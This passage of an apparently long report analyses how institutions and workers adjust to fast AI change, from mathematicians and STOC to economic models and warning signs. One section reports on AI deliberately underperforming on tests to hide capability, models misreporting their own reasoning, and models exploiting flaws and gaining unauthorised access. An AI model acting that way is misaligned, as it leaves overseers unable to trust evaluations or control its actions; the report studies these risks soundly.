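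The October release provoked a larger response. Proofs and Prompts' *100+ reactions to 100+ solutions* (2026) collects signed comments that mathematicians sent within days. Xiaolei Wu woke up to find that almost all the major open problems in group theory had been solved. Wu had expected this, but perhaps a year later. Henry Bradford found it "impossible to know how one should respond", and worried that bright young people would no longer have a reason to spend years learning the craft. Henry Wilton, who cared about at least a dozen of the problems, called the release "a tsunami that we have no time to prepare for" and expected it to take months to check and digest the solutions.

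These are first reactions from people who chose to write in, so they are good evidence of shock but cannot show how long it lasted. The shock also had causes other than speed. Wilton also objected that OpenAI had not named the papers' authors, submitted the papers to journals or explained how often its models failed. Nicholas Williams was sad that the ability to solve problems no longer set mathematicians apart, and he might have been just as sad if AI had taken twenty years to develop that ability.

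If OpenAI had released one result a month, the 372 results would have taken 31 years. Williams would have eventually suffered the same loss, but Wilton could have read the proofs as they came out, and Bradford's students could have seen how the profession was changing before committing to it.

Other mathematicians welcomed the results. Roman Sauer was stunned to find his favourite technique in the solutions to two unrelated problems, and concluded that mathematicians should take a much broader view of their work. In *The Mathocalypse*, the computer scientist Scott Aaronson (2026) called 6 October one of the biggest days in the history of mathematics. His wife, Dana Moshkovitz, had worked for years towards a proof of the Unique Games Conjecture, a central claim about which problems are hard to solve even approximately. OpenAI's proof at least showed that she had been right to believe it. She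 found the paper impossible to read without AI help, but could imagine a "heavenly" future for people with creative ideas that AI could check and carry out.

The Association for Human Mathematics condemned the release, saying "Mathematicians did not ask for this work to be done." Aaronson thought this objection untenable. He argued that open problems are there for anyone to solve, and that the group had given no reason why the wider public would benefit if AI companies left the problems alone.

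This dispute exposes a weakness in the test. The results were good for mathematical knowledge, but many mathematicians had reason to fear for their careers, so the change was not good for everyone it affected. Braverman (2026), in *Owning Mathematics When Proofs Are Cheap*, compares the situation to someone inventing alchemy at noon and the price of gold collapsing by dinner, which would delight people who wanted gold but ruin those whose savings were in it. Mathematicians' distress therefore can't show that a change that was good for everyone would also cause strain. The workload of their institutions is better evidence, because papers take time to read whether or not readers welcome them.

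### Rules rewritten between one deadline and the next

Researchers in theoretical computer science, the mathematical study of what computers can do and how efficiently, publish much of their best work through conferences. One of the most important, the Symposium on Theory of Computing (STOC), received about 800 submissions in each of 2025 and 2026. For 2027, its programme committee expected between 1,200 and 1,600, or many more if it did nothing. The STOC list shows 1,665, about 17 for each of the committee's 99 members.

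STOC's *Explaining the New Policies* describes how the committee responded after AI made it much easier to write papers on important open problems without understanding them. The committee feared a flood of papers, many of them mediocre, and talks by authors who could not answer basic questions. It limited each author to five submissions, ended anonymity, and made all submissions public. It allowed authors and reviewers to use AI as long as they disclosed it. Authors also had to record a talk of 20 to 30 minutes about their paper, and one of them had to appear in the recording and give the talk in person. According to STOC's *Author Video Instructions*, reviewers may reject a paper for a poor talk without considering the paper's technical merits.

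That last rule makes the author's understanding a condition of publication, which is a large change for a field whose members prided themselves on judging proofs. Understanding used to be almost guaranteed, because few people could prove a hard theorem without it. The committee calls all the rules experiments and plans to revise them. Nobody knows yet how well they work, since authors will not hear the decisions until February 2027.

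The limit on submissions would have been useful whether the extra papers were brilliant or worthless, because a committee that can discuss 800 papers properly can't do the same for 1,665. To that extent, the strain did not depend on whether the change was good or bad.

Etingof and Gerovitch (2026), in *Mathematics of the Future*, propose a more ambitious change for the whole profession. They call the growth of mathematical knowledge "extremely exciting" but think it has a serious downside. Careers in mathematics have depended on who proved what first, which they call an ownership culture. They want to replace it with a culture that values understanding, judgement and the ability to explain. Departments would hire people based on talks, discussions and oral examinations rather than on papers alone. Graduate students would get more mentoring and collaborative work. Mathematicians would interpret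 what AI produces and repair errors in the existing literature, and research groups would use AI together and check its output carefully. Those who preferred to work without AI could do so.

Some of their reasons for optimism are practical. Donors have endowed many posts for academic mathematics, and universities generally can't spend that money on anything else. Teaching also changes slowly. This inertia makes universities late to adapt, but it would also protect the people who work in them, at least for a while.

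Etingof and Gerovitch dated their plan 5 October 2026. OpenAI released the 372 results the next day.

Mathematicians lived with part of the change before the rest arrived. They had five months between the Erdős result in May and the October release, and some people used them. In early August, *A track system for handling submissions to competitive TCS conferences* (Feige, 2026) proposed a new way for theory conferences to sort papers. A conference that meets once a year could change its rules in time for the next deadline, but a doctoral student halfway through a thesis on one of the 372 problems could not do much in five months. On 4 December, two weeks after the proof of the Riemann hypothesis, the organisers of another leading theory conference were still surveying researchers on how it should change.

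So the change in mathematics was fast but not instantaneous. Those few months gave conferences time to adjust, but they were hardly enough for people to adjust their careers. If the change had happened all at once, conferences would have had no time either.

### Letting the AI manage the adjustment

All this assumes that people have to do the adjusting. If the change is good because a superintelligence is well designed and shares human aims, it could perhaps do most of the adjusting itself. Bostrom (2026), in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, suggests that such a system could advise people on the consequences of major decisions, help them avoid wars, and "steer or stabilize" developments that might otherwise go wrong. Sarma's view that a hard takeoff could be less disruptive than a soft one rests on a similar hope.

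Mathematics already offers some support for this, in three cases where AI reduced a burden that AI had created. Moshkovitz used an OpenAI model to piece together a claim that was scattered across the Unique Games paper. Computer-checked proofs accompanied 42 per cent of the October results, so people did not have to verify those arguments line by line. STOC lets reviewers use AI to check proofs and find earlier work.

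In the health ministry example, AI that prepared each decision well enough to raise the ministry's pace from ten a month to sixty would cut the backlog from a year to two months. Letting the AI decide would eliminate the backlog, but the ministers would need to know that they could trust it. A sudden transition would make this hard to establish, because nobody would have had time to see how the system behaved when it had less power. People who had watched a system give good advice on small matters for five years would have some grounds for relying on it in large ones. After an overnight jump, they would have only whatever tests they had run on weaker systems.

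Some adjustments also consist of people making up their own minds. Braverman argues that AI can help mathematicians explore and evaluate questions but cannot decide what matters to them. The same applies to a country choosing how to share new wealth, or a family deciding how to live when nobody needs their work. An AI might predict their choice correctly, but many people would object to having it imposed before they had chosen.

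A benign superintelligence might well understand this and introduce its inventions at a pace people could follow. That would be an excellent outcome. It would also mean that sudden change had been a problem even with good intentions behind it, and that the AI had solved the problem by making the change gradual.

### The price of waiting

Slowing down a good change delays its benefits. About 170,000 people die every day, and Bostrom thinks superintelligence could eventually prevent most deaths from disease and ageing. He compares building it to a dangerous operation on a patient with severe heart disease who will certainly die without it, rather than to Russian roulette, as other writers have.

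His simplest calculation considers only people who are alive now. Suppose they have 40 years left on average. If superintelligence brought everyone's risk of death down to that of a healthy 20-year-old, about 0.07 per cent a year, and kept it there, they could expect to live about 1,400 years. If launching it carries a probability *x* of killing everyone at once, it raises life expectancy when

(1 − x) × 1,400 > 40

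This holds for any *x* below about 97 per cent, but that threshold depends heavily on the figure of 1,400 years. If people gained only 20 years, for a total of 60, it would drop to 33 per cent.

That calculation compares launching now with never launching. Bostrom also asks how long to wait if safety research makes the launch less dangerous every year. Suppose the risk of catastrophe starts at 50 per cent and falls by a tenth of its value each year, while one person in 40 dies in each year of waiting. The first year of delay cuts the risk by 5 percentage points. The people who die that year lose their chance of a much longer life, but the launch would have succeeded only half the time, so their loss is equivalent to about 1.25 points, and waiting is clearly better. After nine years the risk is down to 19 per cent, and another year would cut it by only about 2 points, which is about equal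 to the loss from that year's deaths. In this example, the best time to launch is therefore after nine years. In most of the cases he considers, Bostrom also finds that the best delay is less than ten years.

The example probably overstates the harm of a short delay. At 170,000 deaths a day, about 62 million people die each year, which is less than 1 per cent of the world's population rather than one in 40. A lower death rate in the early years would justify waiting several years longer. The calculation also excludes people not yet born, who would never live if humanity went extinct. Bostrom chose this narrow viewpoint deliberately, and wrote in the LessWrong discussion of *Optimal timing for superintelligence* that he would not argue it was the correct one.

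The calculation does establish that delaying a good change needs a justification. In Bostrom's model, the justification is a lower risk of catastrophe. A delay to help people adjust is much harder to justify, because it is difficult to think of a form of disorientation as bad as the deaths that even a short delay would allow. If superintelligence would eventually prevent nearly all deaths, a one-month delay would mean about five million more deaths.

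However, postponing one step does not always delay the benefit. Suppose a new drug is ready today but the authorities would take twelve months to approve it. If the developer waited six months before submitting it, and the authorities used that time to shorten their procedure to five months, patients would get the drug after eleven months, a month sooner than if the developer had submitted it immediately. Time spent preparing delays a benefit much less when a lack of preparation is already holding it up.

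For many settings of his model, Bostrom favours moving quickly until the capability exists and then pausing briefly before full deployment, or "swift to harbor, slow to berth". A pause at that point would also help institutions, because they would know what they were preparing for instead of having to guess years ahead. But Bostrom warns that a badly run pause could do more harm than good.

Mathematics is a case where waiting would have done little harm. Aaronson knew of no direct practical use for any of the 372 results, though he expected some to lead to one eventually. It is hard to see how anyone would have died if OpenAI had released them over a year, so Wilton's complaint about the lack of time is stronger than a similar complaint about a cancer drug would be. But OpenAI could not have guaranteed a year's delay on its own. As Aaronson points out, the same capabilities will soon be available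 to anyone with a subscription to a leading AI system, and some of those people would have worked on the same problems.

### What institutions can prepare without knowing the sign

Some preparations help whether a sudden change is good or bad. A health ministry that can quickly call in extra staff, and has already settled who can make which decisions in an emergency, would clear its backlog faster after either a plague or a cure. STOC's limit of five papers per author is a small example of this kind of preparation. A government can invest in the ability to make many decisions quickly even if it doesn't know whether AI will bring mostly good or mostly bad surprises.

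The preparations also differ. A cure for ageing would require factories, a way to decide who gets treated first, and pension schemes that could stay solvent if members live for centuries. A dangerous new pathogen would require surveillance, protective equipment and the power to close laboratories. Money spent preparing for one does little to prepare for the other, and a regulator should approve applications faster in the first case but refuse them faster in the second. A single AI system could bring both changes in the same year, so the regulator may need technical staff who can quickly tell them apart, and few governments could hire such staff at short notice.

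A profession that wants a good change delayed should be able to say how it would use the extra time and who would go without the benefits in the meantime. If a system is dangerous, whoever wants to release it sooner should have to justify doing so.

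## What a period of adjustment does and how long institutions need

Mathematicians had a few months to start adjusting to AI. According to the second claim about a wall, a sudden transition would not leave people even a few months. How much people would lose depends on how they would have used the time.

A period of adjustment lets institutions find some mistakes while they are still small. Suppose an AI system that prescribes drugs makes a dangerous error once in every 10,000 prescriptions. If a few clinics try it and together write 1,000 prescriptions a day, the error will probably turn up within a couple of weeks and endanger one patient. If every clinic in a large country starts using it on the same day and they write 10 million prescriptions that day, the error will endanger about 1,000 patients before anyone knows of it. A small trial would still miss some problems, such as a shortage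 that occurs only when thousands of clinics order the same drug at once.

A gradual transition would give workers time to move to other jobs. If a profession loses one member in 40 to retirement each year, it can shrink by a quarter in ten years without layoffs if employers stop hiring. But if a quarter of the work disappears all at once, many people in mid-career lose their jobs together and compete for the same vacancies.

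Defenders also benefit from a gradual change. If AI hacking tools improve slowly, a bank can repair the flaws that weak tools find before criminals get stronger tools. If the strong tools come first, the bank and the criminals learn of all the flaws at about the same time, and a criminal needs only one unrepaired flaw.

Law and custom usually come last, after people have tried several arrangements. British railway companies built lines to rival gauges until Parliament settled the matter with the Gauge Act of 1846, and the United States had more than twenty incompatible gauges before its Civil War. Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, uses the railways to show how one early decision can steer an industry for a long time, because everyone then builds around it. A legislature that has to choose in a hurry may therefore be stuck with its choice long afterward.

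### A model of the gap

A simple model shows how the length of a transition affects the strain on institutions. It is an illustration and can't forecast anything.

Let *S* be the size of the change and *T* the number of years over which technology brings it about at an even pace. The gap, *G*, is the part of the change to which institutions have not yet adjusted. Suppose they close it at a rate proportional to its size, with *a* as the adjustment rate. While the technology is still changing,

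dG/dt = S/T − aG

The gap is largest at the end of the rise, when it reaches

(S/(aT))(1 − e^(−aT))

The half-life is easier to think about than *a*. It is the time institutions need to close half of a gap once technology stops moving. It equals about 0.69 divided by *a*, so a half-life of five years means *a* is about 0.14. The table gives the peak gap as a percentage of the whole change.

| Length of the rise | Half-life of six months | Half-life of five years | Half-life of fifteen years |
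|---|---|---|---|
| Overnight | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| Two years | 34 | 87 | 96 |
| Ten years | 7 | 54 | 80 |
| Twenty years | 4 | 34 | 65 |

For an institution with an adjustment half-life of five years, a two-year rise is almost as abrupt as an instant one. When the rise ends, the institution still has 87 per cent of the change left to adjust to, and the transition would have to last more than a decade to bring that below half. This share depends only on the ratio of the rise's length to the half-life, so an organisation that adjusts ten times faster would have the same share left after a two-year rise as the slower one would after a twenty-year rise.

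The table may understate the gap even for a twenty-year transition, because the model spreads the change evenly. If capability instead doubles ten times at regular intervals over those twenty years, the peak gap for the institution with the five-year half-life is about 71 per cent rather than 34 per cent.

*Preparing for AI labour shocks should be a resilience priority for Europe*, a 2025 paper from the Centre for Future Generations, a think tank, proposes that the European Union stress-test what would happen if half of all knowledge work became automatable within three to five years, rather than the 20 to 25 that planners commonly assume. The tests would cover whether unemployment offices could cope if finance, administration and the professions all shed staff at once, how colleges would respond if whole degree programmes lost their value, and who would pay taxes if profits soared while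 employment fell. With a five-year half-life, the shorter timetable raises the peak gap from roughly 30 per cent to between 72 and 82 per cent.

A slower rise lowers the peak gap and spreads the strain over more years, but it doesn't reduce the total. The gap summed over all the years until it closes is *S*/*a*, however long the rise takes. With a five-year half-life, that is equivalent to about seven years of the full gap.

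So the case for a slower change depends on whether large gaps are disproportionately harmful. They often are. A court with a small backlog makes people wait, but if the backlog grows large enough, people stop taking their disputes to court. If harm grows with the square of the gap, spreading the change over twenty years instead of making it overnight cuts the total harm by about half, while spreading it over two years cuts the harm by only 9 per cent. If harm is proportional to the gap, neither reduces it.

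Real institutions don't follow the formula. In an emergency, some respond faster and others become unable to act. The model also assumes that institutions start adjusting immediately and move towards arrangements that are good for the people who depend on them.

### How long factories and workers took

The five-year half-life is made up, so it helps to compare it with cases where economists have measured adjustment. The standard case is the electrification of American factories. Thomas Edison opened his first central generating stations in 1881. *Understanding Digital Technology's Evolution and the Path of Measured Productivity Growth* (David, 2000) reports that electric motors still made up well under half a per cent of the mechanical power in manufacturing at the end of the 1880s. Their share was about 5 per cent in 1899 and 11 per cent in 1904, and it passed 50 per cent only in the 1920s.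 By 1929, 45 years after a factory first used an electric motor, it was about 78 per cent (Devine, 1983).

Going from 5 to 78 per cent in thirty years implies an average half-life of about 14 years. But change was much slower in the early years than in the later ones, whereas in the model institutions move fastest at the start, when the gap is largest. If institutions generally behave like those factories, the model's results for sudden change are too optimistic.

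Factory owners were slow to adopt electric motors partly because a motor was of limited use by itself. David finds that the large rise in manufacturing productivity between 1919 and 1929 was associated with the unit drive system, in which each machine has its own motor. He argues that a technology of this kind needs new buildings, equipment, skills, forms of organisation, regulations and habits of mind, and that putting them all in place usually takes decades. Productivity may even suffer in the meantime, while firms spend money on ideas that fail.

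However, some of the delay occurred because electrical technology was still improving, not because factories failed to adjust. David stresses that the technology's improvement and its spread depended on each other. A factory owner who waited until 1915 may have been sensibly waiting for a better motor. We therefore can't infer from electrification how long factories would have needed if the motors of 1929 had been available and cheap in 1881.

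The surge of Chinese imports into the United States is a better test of how workers cope, because the pressure on them rose and then stopped rising. China's share of world manufacturing exports rose from 3.1 per cent in 1991 to 17.6 per cent in 2015, but its advance in the American market levelled off around 2010. Economists had expected the losses to be mild and widely shared. They thought that if a furniture factory closed in North Carolina, its workers would move to other industries or towns and end up little worse off than similar workers in Houston.

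Autor, Dorn and Hanson (2021), in *On the Persistence of the China Shock*, compared local labour markets that were more and less exposed to Chinese imports. The damage was still visible in 2019, nine years after the pressure had levelled off. Import competition had lowered the share of people working in manufacturing by 1.54 percentage points, and 86 per cent of that loss showed up as lower overall employment, so other work replaced few of the lost factory jobs. Few people left, and the population fell detectably only among immigrants and American-born adults aged 25 to 39.

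With a half-life of five years, the exposed regions would have closed 71 per cent of their remaining gap between 2010 and 2019. The persistence of the damage suggests a much longer half-life. The paper offers two partial explanations. Many of these regions had few of the college graduates that growing industries wanted to hire, and many relied on a narrow range of industries, so one firm's decline hurt its neighbours. The paper also found that employment in coal-mining regions remained low more than 25 years after the industry's downturn began in 1980.

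*Places versus People* (Autor, Dorn and colleagues, 2025), a later study with better data, followed individual workers from 2000 to 2019. It found that the places exposed to imports more than regained the jobs they had lost, but that most of the people who had lost those jobs did not benefit. The new jobs were in health care, education, retail and hospitality, and many were poorly paid. They went largely to immigrants and to young people who had been below working age when the imports arrived. Former factory workers did not fully recover their earnings, though most kept working. They aged in place and became even less likely to move away.

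A region can therefore finish adjusting even though many of its inhabitants never do. Autor and colleagues call the process "generational", and a generation is far longer than any fast or moderate takeoff people discuss. The pressure from imports built up over almost two decades and still did lasting harm.

### Whether a slower change would have been better

Lehr and Restrepo (2024), in *Optimal Gradualism*, try to work out how fast such a change should be. In their model, each kind of job is an island. A new technology does the work on some islands more cheaply, so wages there fall while wages elsewhere rise. Workers leave the disrupted islands at a constant rate as they find new jobs or learn new skills. The model above also assumes a fixed adjustment rate, but Lehr and Restrepo base theirs on data.

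The data on the automation of routine work, such as clerical and production jobs, cover Americans who held those jobs in 1985. By 2007 their incomes had grown 16 per cent less than those of comparable workers. That was about 70 per cent of the loss they would have had if none had escaped the fall in wages for routine work, which implies that few had escaped it. Lehr and Restrepo estimate that only 2.7 per cent of the workers left disrupted jobs each year, and that the rate was 1.8 per cent in industries facing Chinese imports.

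Those rates mean half-lives of about 26 and 39 years. Retirement speeds up the adjustment because young people start their careers in jobs that the technology hasn't disrupted. The paper allows 2 per cent a year for this turnover, which shortens the half-lives to about 15 and 18 years. At the end of a two-year transition, a workforce adjusting this slowly would still have about 95 per cent of the adjustment left to make, so for workers an overnight transition would differ little from a two-year one.

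Lehr and Restrepo then calculate which taxes on the new technology would do the most good, weighing everyone's welfare equally. For routine jobs, the best tax starts at between 7 and 16 per cent, depending on how well workers can save, borrow and share risks, and then shrinks over time. Without the tax, automation makes the disrupted workers 1 to 3 per cent worse off and everyone else 8 per cent better off. The tax improves the disrupted workers' outcome by 2 to 4 percentage points and reduces everyone else's gain by 1 or 2. The best initial tax for Chinese imports is similar.

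The paper finds that slower technological progress would have made things worse, even with no tax in place. If automation had advanced at half the speed, overall welfare would have been 0.42 per cent lower. The equivalent loss for Chinese imports is 0.05 per cent. A small tax discourages only those uses of a technology that were barely worthwhile, and it raises money that the government can hand out, whereas slower progress makes every use more expensive and raises no revenue. On this analysis, it is better to have an invention early and phase it in than to wait for it. Bostrom similarly prefers reaching superintelligence quickly and then pausing before full deployment, though for different reasons.

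The paper also considers Colombia's drastic cut in import tariffs between 1990 and 1992, which the government could have made as slowly as it liked. Workers left the affected industries at about 3 per cent a year, and Lehr and Restrepo calculate that at that rate tariffs should still have been at a quarter of their original level ten years after the reform began. Cutting tariffs as fast as Colombia did would have made sense only if workers had moved at 20 per cent a year.

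Colombia's government originally planned to go slowly. It hurried because it feared that firms wouldn't restructure if they doubted the reform would last, and that opponents might stop it halfway. The model's ideal path requires a government that can keep a promise for a decade, which few people would count on.

These results apply only partly to AI. Workers in the model can always move to an undisrupted island where wages are rising. If AI could do nearly every job, moving would help them little, and the half-life would no longer be useful. The model also includes only income, and a slower advance that reduced the risk of a catastrophe could be worth far more than 0.42 per cent.

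### Whether AI would spread slowly after a jump

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor believe that AI will take a long time to cause changes that people feel. They made the case in their 2025 essay *AI as Normal Technology*, and oliviahelens quotes the main passages before disputing them in *AI is Not Normal Technology*. Narayanan and Kapoor distinguish between new AI methods, the products that companies build with them, and the use that people make of those products. A company can release a product worldwide in a day, but people still have to change how they work and learn what can go wrong. Organisations limit the pace, as they did with electricity, and so "Diffusion occurs over decades, not years." If Narayanan and Kapoor are right, even a sudden advance in the laboratory would reach most people gradually.

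Narayanan and Kapoor cite a survey from August 2024 in which 40 per cent of American adults used generative AI. Most of them used it so seldom that it accounted for only 0.5 to 3.5 per cent of working hours. Personal computers had reached only 20 per cent of adults after three years, but a computer was expensive, so Narayanan and Kapoor think AI may be spreading more slowly than computers did, after allowing for cost and hours of use.

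In her reply, oliviahelens says that better comparisons are social media, search engines and smartphones, which spread over years rather than decades. She adds that a survey of adults leaves out the AI that companies build into their own systems, and probably misses the heaviest users. She grants that institutions are slow, but says this is a fact about institutions and doesn't make the technology normal.

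Economic statistics up to 2025 fit the slow view. CFG reports that organisations using AI were advertising 12 per cent fewer non-AI jobs, yet unemployment in the European Union was 5.8 per cent, slightly lower than a year before. Figures from inside AI companies in 2026 show much faster change. At Anthropic, the share of research and development work left largely to AI rose from 1 to 26 per cent in five months, whereas American factories took five years to go from 5 to 11 per cent electric power.

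Anthropic is close to the most favourable case possible for rapid adoption, since its staff build the technology and can rearrange their own work around it. Its experience still shows that diffusion need not take decades. Makrehchi (2025), in *Three Lenses on the AI Revolution*, suggests that AI resembles earlier technologies if labour markets, schools and the law adapt to it within years, but may be a real break if it overwhelms them within months. By that test, theoretical computer science publishing came close to a break in 2026, whereas European employment as a whole showed no sign of one in 2025.

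Whether a jump in capability would speed up diffusion depends on what is delaying it. A company that has to check everything an AI system writes saves little time by using it, and a far more reliable system would remove that obstacle immediately. A jump might also shorten delays that come from having to reorganise, because a system that could do an office worker's entire job, with the same software and instructions, would require less reorganisation than one that does a third of it. But a rule that a doctor must sign each prescription would stay in force until somebody changed it, however good the system was.

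Slow diffusion would therefore probably protect people in licensed professions for longer than people whose work consists of sending files to clients. It would not protect anyone from misuse, because a hospital has to defend itself against the criminals who adopt AI fastest, even if its own staff take ten years to adopt the same tools.

### Whether AI can make institutions faster

A fast transition would be easier to absorb if AI also shortened institutions' half-lives, but only a large reduction would help much. In a two-year transition, cutting an institution's half-life from five years to two and a half lowers the peak gap only from 87 to 77 per cent. Lowering it to 34 per cent would require a half-life of six months, which means adjusting ten times as fast as with the original five years.

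Suppose a new law takes two years: a year for research and drafting, six months for public consultation, and six months for debate and for giving notice to those it affects. If AI did the research and drafting in two weeks, the law would still take more than a year. Legislators could shorten the other stages, but those stages exist so that people can read a proposal, object to it and prepare for it. AI could help people read faster, but they would still need time to make up their minds.

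The personal computer is a discouraging precedent. David describes how office workers in the 1980s gained tools that made many tasks easier, but even a business letter came to involve company templates, file servers, backups and technical support. By 1990 personal computers could match earlier mainframes, but organisations had not rebuilt the way they handled information. They had mostly started with whatever was easiest to change. An AI agent might do better because it can take over a whole procedure, including the templates and backups, but only if the organisation is willing to hand the procedure over.

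Colombia's experience suggests that the speed of government may not be the main constraint. The government changed the tariffs in two years without any AI, but Colombian workers kept moving at 3 per cent a year. AI tutors could perhaps teach a displaced worker a new trade in half the time, but they would be less help to a 55-year-old who owns a house in a declining town and has parents nearby.

### Why gradual change is not necessarily safe

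Long transitions have their own danger, which is that institutions could adapt perfectly to AI and, in doing so, stop serving people. The gap model can't represent this danger because it counts a gap of zero as success.

In 2025, Jan Kulveit and colleagues called this danger gradual disempowerment. As Jedlička summarises their argument, people can lose influence without any AI system seizing power, because AI becomes better than human experts in one field after another and people are no longer needed. Companies replace workers first, then decision-makers. AI-generated material comes to dominate culture, and some of it may exploit human weaknesses. Governments rely on AI for administration until the state works efficiently with hardly any democratic participation. Each step follows from ordinary incentives, and the result is practically impossible to reverse.

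A government that gets most of its revenue from taxes on wages has a selfish reason to keep its citizens healthy, educated and employed. If most of that revenue came from taxes on AI companies instead, the government would lose that reason, leaving only goodwill and the need to win votes.

People could hand over most of their decisions to AI without any single step being large enough to alarm anyone. If they hand over 5 per cent of their remaining decisions each year, after twenty years they will still make 36 per cent of the decisions they make now, and after fifty years 8 per cent. Institutions would have ample time to adjust throughout. A longer adjustment period wouldn't help, because the problem is that people adjust to AI by handing decisions over to it.

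Atoosa Kasirzadeh, whose 2025 scenario Jedlička also discusses, expects gradual change to end in an irreversible collapse. In her account, AI-assisted manipulation, security threats, surveillance, economic disruption and violations of rights each do limited damage, but together they weaken society until a chain of failures brings it down.

Jedlička, writing in August 2026, doubts that people would put up with all this. He objects that both scenarios contain only feedback that makes matters worse, and that people in them are mere onlookers. New technology has often provoked organised resistance. The Luddites, who were English textile workers, broke power looms in 1811 and 1812, and farm labourers destroyed threshing machines in the 1830s. Many of the workers AI threatens are highly skilled professionals, who may organise better than the Luddites did. Jedlička can imagine a political struggle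 between people whose livelihoods depend on AI and people it has displaced. He also expects Europe, China and the United States to diverge because their institutions differ, which makes a uniform worldwide slide less likely.

His most interesting suggestion is that the expectation of powerful AI could cause an upheaval before the AI exists. He calls this a "social singularity" and compares it to a bank run, in which customers who believe a bank will fail withdraw their money and so make it fail. If school-leavers became convinced that AI would make degrees worthless within three years, many might stop applying to universities the following autumn, and some universities would close even if the forecast turned out to be wrong. The change would be abrupt for the universities even though AI capability had risen gradually.

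This is a strong objection to the idea that the decline would be smooth, but a weaker one to the idea that people would end up powerless. Jedlička accepts that the direct effect of machine-breaking was often short-lived, that suppressing a revolt can strengthen the existing order, and that gradual disempowerment could go on for a long time before any unrest interrupted it. Kulveit and colleagues consider revolt but assume that a security force equipped with AI would contain it.

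Resistance also gets harder as the transition goes on. In 2023, American screenwriters demanded limits on the use of AI, and they had bargaining power because studios still needed people to write scripts. Workers can't strike once AI has replaced them. A gradual transition gives people years in which employers and governments still depend on them, but it will be safer than a sudden one only if they use those years to win protections that outlast that dependence.

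## Whether a sudden transition would come without warning

Workers need warning of a change to win protections while employers still depend on them, and governments need it to rewrite laws in time. The third claim about a wall is that a sudden transition would come without warning.

A warning is useful only if a sign of the coming change exists, someone sees it, people with the power to respond believe it, and they act. Before a flood, for example, a river rises upstream, an engineer reads the gauge, the mayor believes the engineer, and the mayor orders an evacuation. If each of these four steps has an 80 per cent chance of succeeding once the earlier ones have succeeded, the town has only about a 41 per cent chance of getting out in time. Making any one step certain to succeed would raise that to just 51 per cent.

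People can also know what is coming without knowing when. Residents of San Francisco know that a large earthquake will strike eventually, so they can strengthen their buildings, but nobody can tell them when to evacuate.

### Whether there would be a sign

In *The Coming Technological Singularity*, Vinge expected some warning, though the trigger itself might surprise everyone. He imagined bewildered researchers protesting that their earlier models had been catatonic and that they were "just tweaking some parameters". But he thought people would see more and more symptoms as the event approached. Machines would take over higher and higher-level jobs, and radical ideas would become commonplace within months instead of decades.

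How much warning a sudden transition would give depends on its cause. A runaway feedback loop in AI research should show up early in the figures that AI companies keep on their own research, but a transition that depends on one missing ability may give no warning before it happens.

More troublingly, an AI system might hide the sign. Developers learn what a system can do mainly by testing it. Suppose a system could recognise a test, and had an aim that its developers would obstruct if they knew how capable it was. It would have a reason to do badly on purpose. Its scores would stay flat while its ability rose, and people would experience a jump when it stopped holding back. *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Mills, 2026), a report for the news site Axios, quotes a researcher who thinks models smarter than people "will in fact be able to trick us successfully".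 Mills's sources also said that the most advanced internal models sometimes give misleading accounts of their own reasoning, and that researchers had relied on these accounts to catch bad behaviour.

The main reply to the argument from concealment is that hiding an ability well is difficult. A system must want to hide it, recognise every test and fail each one convincingly. Systems will probably acquire this aim and these skills gradually, and one that tries to hide its ability but does so clumsily will give itself away. This reply resembles Christiano's view that people will build an AI that is mediocre at self-improvement before they build one that is great at it.

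The reply is much stronger if capability rises gradually than if it jumps. Suppose five successive systems try to hide what they can do, and developers have a 50 per cent chance of catching the first, then 40, 30, 20 and 10 per cent for the others. If those chances are independent, developers have an 85 per cent chance of catching at least one. If capability jumps straight to the level of the fifth system, they have a 10 per cent chance.

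Developers can also destroy the evidence by accident. If they see a model misbehave and train it until the misbehaviour disappears, they may have removed the whole problem or only the part they could see.

Even so, weaker systems have already shown some of the danger. GovAI's *Trust but Verify* (2026) notes that AI models have found and exploited software flaws nobody knew about, and have gained unauthorised access to outside databases. According to Mills, unreleased models were behind some of the most shocking incidents, including a hack of Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models. These incidents make it hard to argue that powerful AI would arrive with no sign at all, but they give little indication of when it would arrive. A government that knew only that something dangerous was coming would be in the same position as San Francisco.

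### Who would see it

Employees of the companies that build the models see the signs first. More than two dozen people familiar with the internal debates at Anthropic and OpenAI told Mills that both companies have unreleased models far more powerful than their released ones, and are struggling to make them safe enough for the public. An Anthropic mathematician used an unreleased version of Claude to present a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, so outsiders glimpsed that model's abilities only when the proof appeared.

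Early access to a model can make a large difference to the company that has it. In *Living One Model Ahead* (Liberty, 2026), Thibault Sottiaux, who leads work on OpenAI's coding tool Codex, says GPT-6 Astra was probably the company's biggest competitive advantage before its general release. His team became so much more productive that it brought some of its plans forward by six months.

The gap between internal and public models may widen. Patel (2026), in *Anthropic & OpenAI should release their secret internal models*, points out that a fixed release delay hides more progress when progress is faster. If capability doubles once a year, a six-month delay makes the internal model 1.4 times as capable as the public one. If capability doubles every three months, the same delay makes it 4 times as capable.

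Patel also expects the delay to grow. A company that releases a model has to build safeguards and interfaces, deal with lawyers and train the model for tasks such as designing slides, none of which helps it build the next model. Each release might also anger workers whose jobs the model could do. The leading company might come to think that reaching superintelligence first is worth far more than selling its current models.

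Companies have a strong incentive to sell their models rather than keep them secret, because they need customers' money to pay for computing power. But a company could keep selling a good model while withholding a much better one, and its customers might not notice.

Some laws now require AI companies to disclose more. California passed the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, known as SB 53, in September 2025, and AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) compares it with newer laws in New York and Illinois that also cover transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting. GovAI says SB 53 addresses an "evidence dilemma", in which legislators who act too early may lock in rules that don't work, but waiting may leave people unprotected. The Act therefore lets companies design their own safety practices, requires them to disclose the evidence behind those practices, and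 gives government bodies the power to check it.

As passed, SB 53 requires a large developer to publish a safety report on a new frontier model by the time it releases the model. The developer must tell the state's Office of Emergency Services about a critical safety incident within 15 days. It must also send the office summaries of its assessments of catastrophic risk from models it uses only internally, by default every three months, but the public has no right to see them. A leap in capability is not in itself an incident, so if a model suddenly became far more capable and nothing went wrong, California officials might read about it a few months later, and everyone else might have to wait for the release.

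Companies also publish some figures voluntarily, and these can appear sooner. OpenAI's report on how much AI work its researchers were using in mid-August came out three weeks later, in early September. But OpenAI chose what to measure and when to publish, and it could stop publishing at any time.

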